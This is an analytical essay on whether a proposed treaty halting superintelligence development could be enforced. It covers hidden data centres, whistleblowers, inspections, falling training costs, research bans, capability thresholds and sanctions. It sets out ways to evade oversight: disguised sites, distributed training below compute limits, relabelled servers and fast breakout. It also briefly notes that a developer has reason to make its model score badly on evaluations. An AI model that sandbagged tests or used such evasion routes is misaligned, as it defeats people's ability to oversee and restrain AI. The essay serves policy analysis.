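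The main reason is that progress in AI depends heavily on compute, and Plan A lets the declared data centres keep growing. In its scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. The MIRI draft would stop large training runs everywhere, so a secret project of the same size might be the only one making progress, and would face weaker opposition if it succeeded. The decade also depends on when the agreement starts. If a state hides the chips after AI can do most AI research, its project begins much closer to its goal.

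A state could also split a project among many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that new methods could let developers train advanced models this way, with no site large enough to require registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. Each extra site does create new risks for the state, because it needs deliveries, repairs and people who know what it is for. But satellites would help little, so the search would rely on those people and on purchase records.

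### People who might talk

An engineer inside the project can tell inspectors things that photographs don't show. Baker and colleagues recommend programmes through which staff can report violations confidentially, and which accept only reports about the treaty, to protect other secrets. The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each member of staff independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 63% for a project with 1,000 people and 10% for one with 100.

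A government can make that 0.1% much smaller. It can choose loyal people, keep their families in the country, and tell most of them that they are working on something else. Secrecy laws usually help it too. An American engineer who described a classified project to foreign inspectors could go to prison under the Espionage Act, and China also severely punishes people who disclose state secrets. A treaty would have to require its members to allow such reports, and a whistleblower would probably still need asylum abroad.

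Inspectors can also interview researchers separately and compare their stories. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence services can recruit agents or intercept messages without anyone's permission, but they often can't show other states their evidence.

### Inspections at short notice

A state that suspects a particular building can look inside through a challenge inspection, if the treaty allows them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has unusually strong rules for these inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote against it within 12 hours. The host has up to 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival to let them in, and can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

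In the convention's first 25 years, no member used this right. A state that accuses another and finds nothing is embarrassed, may reveal how its spies work, and can expect a demand for an inspection in return. The MIRI draft makes inspections harder still, because both the United States and China must agree to them.

Short notice is essential for inspections because chips are easy to move. In written testimony to a US House committee, Allen described smugglers who knew an inspection was coming and copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other servers. A state would have far more resources for such a trick. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to an undeclared site. In that time, the owner of 1,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run or move the chips elsewhere in a lorry or two.

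The cooling equipment and power lines would be harder to remove. If a state refuses to admit inspectors, other members could treat the refusal itself as a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already presume something is wrong when a state won't cooperate.

### Three channels, or one

The time needed to detect a secret site depends on how likely each detection channel is to expose it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate sizes rather than detection times, but a simple calculation shows how the chances combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year satellites have a 30% chance of exposing a certain site, intelligence services a 30% chance, and whistleblowers a 20% chance. If the channels are independent, the probability that all three fail for a year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.39, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 61%. At the same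 rates, it is 37% after six months and 85% after two years.

Now suppose the government puts the project inside an existing missile base. Satellite images of the base have always shown guards, digging and heavy power use, foreign agents can hardly get in, and everyone who works there is used to keeping secrets. If this cover has a 50% chance of defeating all three channels, the yearly chance of detection falls from 61% to about 30%. The cumulative chance can never exceed 50%, however many years pass, because there is a 50% chance that the cover works permanently. If the cover is certain to work, the chance of detection is zero, however good each channel looks on its own.

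### What inspectors found and what they missed

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, while it was expanding the largest biological weapons programme in history. Estimates of the programme's workforce range from 30,000 to 60,000. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that also made ordinary medicines and so had a plausible civilian reason for its buildings.

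In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The convention had no inspectors who could settle the matter. Convincing evidence from inside came only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

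If 30,000 people worked on the Soviet program from 1975 to 1989, it produced one defector of this importance in 420,000 person-years. At the same rate, an AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.2% chance of exposure each year. The comparison is crude, since Soviet scientists could rarely travel and had no treaty body to report to, but it is a reason not to assume that a large secret project would soon be exposed.

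Iraq is a better test of inspections because inspectors were already visiting its nuclear sites. Before 1991, they regularly went to the research centre at Tuwaitha and checked the material Iraq had declared, but they missed a secret uranium enrichment programme that was partly based there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go wherever they wanted, and they uncovered the programme within months, with help from a defector. At one base, they photographed lorries taking away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

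Even with these powers, inspectors took four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. In 1991, they visited its main factory, Al Hakam, which Iraq said was for making animal feed. They later discovered that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could need, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. Iraq had also secretly destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991 without keeping reliable records, so by 2003 inspectors still could not confirm that they were gone. The United States invaded that year, partly because it believed that Iraq still had such weapons. A state that secretly dismantled its AI chips might have the same difficulty proving it.

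An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Western intelligence services discovered a second Iranian plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, before it had enriched any uranium. Inspectors did not detect Libya's nuclear programme before Muammar Gaddafi gave it up in December 2003, two months after American and British intelligence had helped to intercept a ship carrying parts for it.

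In most of these cases, people and purchases exposed the secret, rather than routine visits to declared sites. A delay of several years in detection would be too long to stop a superintelligence project with a breakout time of six months or a year. AI inspectors would also lack one of nuclear inspectors' best tools, environmental sampling, because AI chips leave no comparable traces in a room after they are removed. In 2003, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in a Tehran workshop even though Iran had renovated it before letting them take samples.

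New technology could make secret projects easier or harder to find than the historical record suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a race in which better simulation and precision manufacturing help states hide nuclear work, while AI that searches satellite images and trade records helps others find it. The result depends on which side improves faster, and the same is probably true of hidden data centres.

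### When inspections help an attacker

Iraq had reasons to obstruct inspectors even when it had little left to hide. Inspectors could learn where its guards, leaders and factories were, which would help anyone planning to bomb them, and American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on the government. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the risk of inspections exposing such information has prevented many agreements that would have benefited both sides.

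For an arms agreement to be possible, monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If even the least intrusive inspection that can detect cheating reveals too much, no agreement is possible, and the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer to stop. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

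A complete register of AI chips would also give an attacker a list of targets. Iran's leaders have seen Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites that inspectors had visited, and other governments will have noticed. Searching for hidden data centres makes the problem worse than inspecting declared ones, because the best hiding places are military sites. A Chinese inspector would have to enter an American missile base to rule out a secret cluster there.

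The United States and China are less vulnerable than Iraq was, since each has nuclear weapons that could survive an attack on its data centres. Inspectors could also learn less, since they might only measure a building's power supply and look for racks of chips while the host covers everything else, as the chemical weapons rules allow. This would probably be enough to find 10,000 chips, but not 100. Less intrusive inspections are therefore more realistic if the treaty only needs to catch large projects.

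### Would a regulator report its own government?

Most proposals leave the daily work to national authorities. *A Narrow Path* calls for AI regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" and would let them shut down projects and dissolve companies. In China, regulators answer to the ruling party. In 2020, the securities regulator stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, after its founder's criticism of financial regulation alarmed the central authorities. The regulator was able to stop a huge company, but it did so when the leadership wanted it to.

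Local officials are another weak point, because they may protect AI companies that bring the growth and investment their careers depend on. When China tried to clean up its air between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed when the central government sent its own inspectors. Beijing could do the same for AI, and could use the party committees already inside technology companies. If China's leaders want the treaty to work, central control could make it easier to enforce against companies and provinces.

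China's civil nuclear industry is a hopeful precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects plants in China alongside the national nuclear authorities. These authorities belong to party-led ministries, yet the arrangement has worked well, which suggests that a regulator can be competent and open to outside checks without being independent. However, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which plants to offer for inspection. The precedent shows that Chinese officials can help foreigners check a declared site, but it is little evidence of whether they would report a secret one run by the army.

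Regulators in an authoritarian state almost certainly wouldn't report a secret project if the country's leaders had ordered it. An American regulator might not either, since a president could classify the project and deny the regulator access. National regulators are useful against companies and local officials, but when the government itself is cheating, the treaty has to rely on foreigners and on individuals willing to defy their own state.

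### Open and closed countries

The United States would still find it harder to keep such a project quiet. It has opposition politicians, independent courts, and newspapers that print leaks. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI explains that its researchers find data centres through news reports and satellite images, then study building permits and company disclosures. These sources provide much more information in an open country. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a widely used estimate of the number of large data centres is probably too low, partly because it misses Chinese ones.

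Both democracies and authoritarian governments have kept large secrets. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports critics who argue that a treaty would restrain democracies, which would be caught cheating, and leave authoritarian governments free to cheat. But the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people without the American public finding out about the atomic bomb, although Soviet spies did. South Korea, also a democracy, secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and disclosed it only in 2004. Chinese officials who remember Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance have no reason to assume that journalists will promptly expose a secret programme in a democracy.

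The difference in openness also gives the United States a reason to want inspections. China can already learn a lot about American AI from permits, company reports and the press. If both countries accepted identical inspections, American officials would probably learn more than Chinese officials would, which makes such inspections less attractive to China.

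## Would compute limits last as training gets cheaper?

Better training methods and data let a later model match an earlier one with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft leaves some margin for this, but while the progress continues, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP offers less protection every year, even if everyone complies.

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a figure from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, perform about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP a second at 40% utilisation, so they need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After three years of threefold gains, an ability that once took 10^24 FLOP needs 27 times less computation, which the sixteen chips can finish in about 68 days. With the faster low-precision arithmetic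 that Scher and colleagues assume, these times fall to about two years and 27 days.

To offset this, the treaty would have to lower the cluster limit just as fast, to about five H100 chips after one year and a fifth of a chip after four. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

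### How fast is training getting cheaper?

Threefold is probably too low. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so it left out improvements in post-training. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of performance on a set of ten benchmarks, he tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach it so far. That amount fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the levels. Overall, he expected a 20-fold drop the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

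As a check, the full version of the post compares two models from the Chinese Qwen family, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the compute, 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It would have been legal under the MIRI draft, while the older one would have been well over the limit. A commenter objected that the method must be unreliable, because it implied that the compute needed falls 2-fold per year at one level of performance and 30,000-fold at another. But the commenter's own forecast for the next year implied a 13-fold fall.

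Other estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, also from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of 10-fold and an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote it, also led the study behind the threefold figure. He warns that his new guess might easily change.

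The table shows how long sixteen H100s would need, at 40% utilisation, to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 230 days |
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 204 days | 68 days |
| 10-fold | 184 days | 18 days | 44 hours |
| 20-fold | 92 days | 4.6 days | 5.5 hours |
| 60-fold | 31 days | 12 hours | 12 minutes |

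A model like that isn't a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, but suppose training one took 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. The training run would fit under the limit in about eight years if efficiency improved threefold a year, four years if it improved tenfold, or three years if it improved twentyfold. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades.

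The higher estimates mostly describe reproducing an ability that another model already has. This is easier than developing a new one, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation). A violator aiming for superintelligence would have no model that capable to copy. The table is therefore a better guide to how soon a small cluster could match the best models that existed when the treaty began than to how soon it could surpass them.

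### Would a cap on compute slow the research too?

Some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's description of the experiment, the transformer cut the compute needed about 6-fold in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold in one of 3 × 10^16. The paper estimates that two such innovations could account for most of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023. On this view, training seemed to get more efficient every year largely because developers kept making their runs bigger.

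If so, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such advances as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms without limiting compute wouldn't work, which supports the MIRI draft's decision to limit both.

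But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the estimate extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. A cap would probably slow progress, but relying on it to do more would be risky.

AI systems that do AI research have the opposite effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying their effect at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further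 acceleration over the next year.

If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, two years of progress would fit into one, so a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. After three years, the sixteen chips would need two and a half days instead of 68. This is only an illustration, because METR measured overall progress at one company, not the fall in compute needed. In a July 2026 report listed under its research on *AI software progress*, Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up and recombining their work.

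### Many small sites, longer thinking and new methods

Developers can also undermine the limits by spreading a training run over many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that developers have already trained several leading models by combining data centres. Those data centres were large and well connected, but Rahman found in simulations that even a network of small, unregistered sites could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit. MIRI's summary puts the hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's maximum, at under $4 billion. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 8,000 clusters of sixteen H100s. A state could afford this, though it would have to hide 8,000 sites or disguise them as unrelated small businesses.

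Such a network would violate the MIRI draft. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests preventing or exposing it by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, although a competent violator might disguise that traffic.

A developer can also improve a model after its main training run. Reasoning models learn during post-training to work through a problem at length before answering, which shifts some computation from training to inference. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. The draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP but sets no limit on how long a finished model may reason before answering.

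Barnett answers that a dangerous amount of AI thinking may need so many chips that only a monitored data centre could supply them. That protection would weaken over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

New methods could make the limits obsolete with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also note that people learn from far less data than today's AI does, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. If one of them needs only a few researchers and ordinary computers, inspectors won't detect it by counting chips.

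### What research would the treaty restrict?

The MIRI draft's remedy is to restrict the research itself. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

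A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member state, would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. It could move the boundary as the field changed, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. The treaty would bar members from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

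The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. It would also allow research on better face recognition, since a program that only recognises faces doesn't bring anyone closer to superintelligence. The research ban would therefore do little against repression.

The boundary would be hard to draw. A way to train a medical model on less data may work as well for a general one. Safety research would be hard to classify too. Training on human feedback helps make models behave as people want, but Ho also lists it among the advances that make large models more capable. Some of the safety work that the halt is meant to make time for might need the division's permission.

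### Could inspectors monitor the researchers?

Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency that knows which researchers work near the boundary of restricted research, penalises those who cross it, and gives people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present. They would also monitor where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from restricted research.

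The number of people this involves depends on who is counted. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 contributors named in the announcements and papers for six leading models, and estimated that the top companies employ around 5,000 researchers. Perhaps a few hundred of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would be easy enough. If each team held four interviews a day on 200 days a year, thirteen teams could do it, and 175 could do the same for 70,000 people. Telling whether the answers were true would be much harder, as would finding a talented student who had never been on the list. Researchers could also move to a country outside the treaty. Barnett adds that governments which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research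 programmes, which makes it hard for an honest government to prove it has none.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check compliance, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready to use, and others may prove undesirable. MIRI recommends starting with whistleblower protections, which need no new technology. It also sees promise in automated reviews that keep the code private and alert a human only when something looks suspicious.

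Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people working on a different approach with ordinary hardware, which is also the kind of project that compute limits are least able to stop.

### Secrecy about nuclear weapons and codes

The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about designing nuclear weapons became secret the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government document. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a federal agency, now decides what the doctrine covers, and the treaty's research division would do the same for AI.

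American courts have never settled whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Under a 1951 law, the government can also forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions, and it has issued hundreds of such orders on patents related to cryptography.

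Nuclear secrecy began while governments employed most of the experts, and a bomb needs rare material as well as knowledge. AI know-how is already spread across private companies, a challenge Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Cryptography may be a better comparison, because it consists of mathematics and code that anyone can copy. The United States controlled it as a munition until 1996, and ordinary phones now use strong encryption. That precedent suggests a government can delay the spread of an idea, but not long enough to sustain a halt of several decades.

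Payment may work better than punishment for some researchers. Starting in 1994, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers a million dollars a year each would cost $5 billion a year, about the 2025 price of 160,000 H100s.

### Scientific freedom, and researchers who aren't human

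Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". But they argue that AI improves through both computing power and better methods, so a treaty that limits only one lets progress continue through the other. They hope the restrictions can be narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. They also point out that scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

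This defence depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely will see a ban on teaching and publishing as doing a lot of harm for little benefit, and a list of researchers could also help a government that wants to intimidate them. The argument is much stronger for someone who believes there is a 10% risk of human extinction. Even then, the restrictions have to work, or they will harm science without adding much safety.

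Restrictions on research may not work if AI does the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of helping much, but METR's findings suggest that this had changed by October 2026. Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do their work, and he mainly advises acting before it can.

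If it is too late for that, Barnett suggests detecting AI research among the work chips do, or letting chips run only approved models. As a last resort, the draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify, which would remove the benefits of existing AI along with the danger.

Small clusters would remain a problem. The best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and the largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, just enough to run one. Deleting the models wouldn't reliably solve this, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Sixteen chips would do research far more slowly than a company's data centres. A lower limit on memory, which Barnett suggests as a defence against distributed training, would also help here.

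### Limits on ability instead of compute

A treaty could avoid the problem of cheaper training by forbidding AI with certain abilities, however little compute it took to train. Anthropic's safety policy has a rule of this kind. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard such a rule is to apply. In early November 2026, the company said it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company already had. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing that judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

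METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. If a treaty set the limit at 2, an accuser could cite the top of that range and the accused could cite the bottom. The public also can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators found most informative because it said the material could help competitors. A rival government would trust that explanation even less.

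These measurements are also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns of this for measurements of the abilities most relevant to AI research. A developer that wants approval also has a reason to make its model score badly. And by the time inspectors can test a model, someone may already have copied it.

The MIRI draft combines the two approaches. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test new models in secret and use the results to adjust the compute limits. This is sensible, but the limits could soon become too low to enforce. If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold each year, the maximum would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP within three years, and sixteen H100s can do that much computation in less than two days. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing Koopmanschap and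 Barten's work on finding hidden chips, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police.

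## Would sanctions work once a violation is found?

Even if inspectors find a violation in time, other states still have to agree that it is a violation and make the violator stop. The MIRI draft includes a procedure for this, and some of its deadlines are set in hours.

### From alarm to penalty

Suppose American officials suspect that a data centre in China is secretly training a large model. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the case would go through four stages:

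1. **Inquiry.** The United States notifies China and tells the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain.
2. **Investigation.** If the explanation isn't good enough, the United States can take the case to the council, which can ask the technical body for documents and hold closed sessions with experts. It can also order a challenge inspection. China then has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time foreign officials may search anyone who leaves.
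3. **Finding.** The council decides whether China has violated the agreement. The draft sets no deadline for this.
4. **Penalty.** The council can require extra monitoring, limit China's AI activities, make it give up chips, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend stronger measures, including military ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state up to ten days to reply. Scher and colleagues shorten this to five days because AI moves quickly, and think even that may be too long. They hope the procedure is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

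Sanctions need only the cooperation of the violator's trading partners, but the forbidden training can continue while economic pressure builds. Confiscating the violator's chips would end the training only if the violator handed them over.

A government with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence can act without waiting for the council. It can restrict trade, restrict the violator's assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. Under the draft, it should try such measures before it considers force, except in emergencies.

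### When the accused has a veto

The council can act only if the United States and China agree, so either can block a finding against itself or a friendly government. The accuser can still impose its own sanctions, but without an official finding it will have more trouble persuading other countries to join.

A veto can block sanctions even when the evidence is good, as it did with Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators from the UN and the convention's own inspectorate later found that its government had attacked civilians with chlorine and sarin. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions over the attacks. Later that year, Russia ended the investigators' work by vetoing an extension of their mandate. Members of the convention partly made up for this in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the inspectorate itself name those responsible for attacks.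 In 2021 they took away Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty given the attacks.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran designed it so that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to stop UN sanctions from returning. Any country in the deal could report to the council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and Britain started this process, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections.

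Snapback solved the problem of getting a decision, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so the sanctions on Iran had large gaps from the start. Iran had begun to exceed the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal, but European governments tried other measures for six years before using snapback.

An AI treaty could make penalties automatic unless both council members, the United States and China, vote to stop them. The accused country could then no longer block penalties alone, but either country could penalise the other with a false accusation. A narrower trigger, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, would be safer because a refusal is hard to fake and easy for everyone to see. The draft's rule that owners must switch off unverifiable chips also doesn't require proof of a violation, but either country could veto its use.

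### How much computing fits into five days?

Suppose a government seizes a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, sends the inspectors home and starts a forbidden training run. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so they pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10^26 in about 29 days.

| Time allowed | Computation by then | Multiple of the 10^24 limit |
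|---|---|---|
| 36 hours, to acknowledge an inquiry | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 |
| 5 days, to explain | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 17 |
| 30 days, for an Iran-style snapback | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 104 |
| 12 months, the notice for leaving the treaty | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,261 |

The run would therefore be far over the limit before the government had to explain anything. That may not be a disaster, because the limit is only a tripwire. If training a superintelligence took 10^28 FLOP, 100,000 chips would need almost eight years to do it, which would give sanctions plenty of time to hurt.

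But a great power that had decided to break out would probably seize more than one data centre. With 10 million H100-equivalents, it could reach 10^28 FLOP in 29 days, if it could get them all to work efficiently on one run. China may hold a tenth of a world stock of 36 million, or about 3.6 million, in which case it would need about 80 days. Real projects also need time for experiments and failed runs, so these times are closer to a minimum than a forecast. Even so, sanctions might have only months to work.

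Breakout could be this fast because the draft lets countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and a firm response would be enough.

### How often do sanctions succeed?

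The best-known count of successful sanctions is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had more than one target or aim, so the book judges 204 outcomes. It scores each outcome from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success, so a success needs at least a 3 on both. This standard is fairly generous, because sanctions need only have contributed modestly to a goal that the country partly achieved.

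By this standard, sanctions succeeded 34% of the time, but the rate depended heavily on what they were for and whom they targeted:

| Sanctions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| For a modest change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 51% |
| To weaken a country's military potential | 31% |
| For another major change of policy | 30% |
| Against a country with previously friendly relations | 46% |
| Against a country with previously hostile relations | 19% |
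| Against a democracy | 47% |
| Against an autocracy | 28% |

The table's less encouraging rows apply to a dispute between the United States and China, because the two are rivals and giving up a superintelligence project would be a major change of policy. Sanctions succeeded against hostile countries only nine times, and in seven of those cases the sanctioning side also used or threatened force.

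Even these figures may be too high. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, an earlier edition of the book counted 40 successes in 115 cases, enough to change the conventional academic view that sanctions rarely work. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five, or about 4% of all cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force and found that the target had never given in in another eight. He classed six more as ordinary trade disputes and the last three as unclear.

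Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, defended its findings, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap arises because the book credits sanctions when they helped, even if military force was also used, while Pape asks whether they can replace force. The book's figures are therefore the better guide if treaty members are also prepared to use force, and Pape's are better if members hope sanctions will make force unnecessary.

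The type of sanction matters too. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but only about 20% for most targeted ones, such as bans on selling luxury goods or sanctions on one sector of the economy. The visa bans in the MIRI draft are narrower than a trade embargo, so they would probably do little on their own.

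A low success rate for sanctions makes enforcement as a whole less likely to work. Suppose, as before, that inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing a secret project and states have an 80% chance of agreeing on it in time. If sanctions then have a 30% chance of stopping the project, the overall chance of stopping it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22%. A state would still expect to gain from cheating unless the loss from being caught were more than three and a half times the gain from success. With Pape's 4% success rate for sanctions, the overall chance falls to about 3%.

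### Sanctions that nobody has to impose

Sanctions work best when the threat alone deters a government, and these success rates leave out most of those cases. Suppose 100 governments are considering a forbidden project, and the threat of sanctions persuades 90 of them not to start. The other ten go ahead, suffer sanctions, and one gives up. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 10%, although the policy prevented or stopped 91 of the 100 projects.

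Data on sanctions suffer from selection bias. Sanctions fall mainly on governments that expected them and went ahead anyway, so the data consist largely of the hardest cases. Governments that give in to a threat also tend to concede more than those that hold out until sanctions begin, but threats that the sanctioning country never had to carry out made up only 4.4% of the data in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*.

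The political scientist Nicholas Miller tested this idea on nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes to build a bomb between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to Brown University (*Nicholas Miller*). In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions against such programmes credible. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) analyses countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using statistics, a new dataset on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

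Miller found that the sanctions mostly failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes that were already under way, but discouraged countries that depended on the United States from starting one. Only isolated, inward-looking governments still pursued the bomb, and sanctions had the least effect on them. The policy therefore looked like a failure, because the countries it deterred never started a programme and were easy to overlook.

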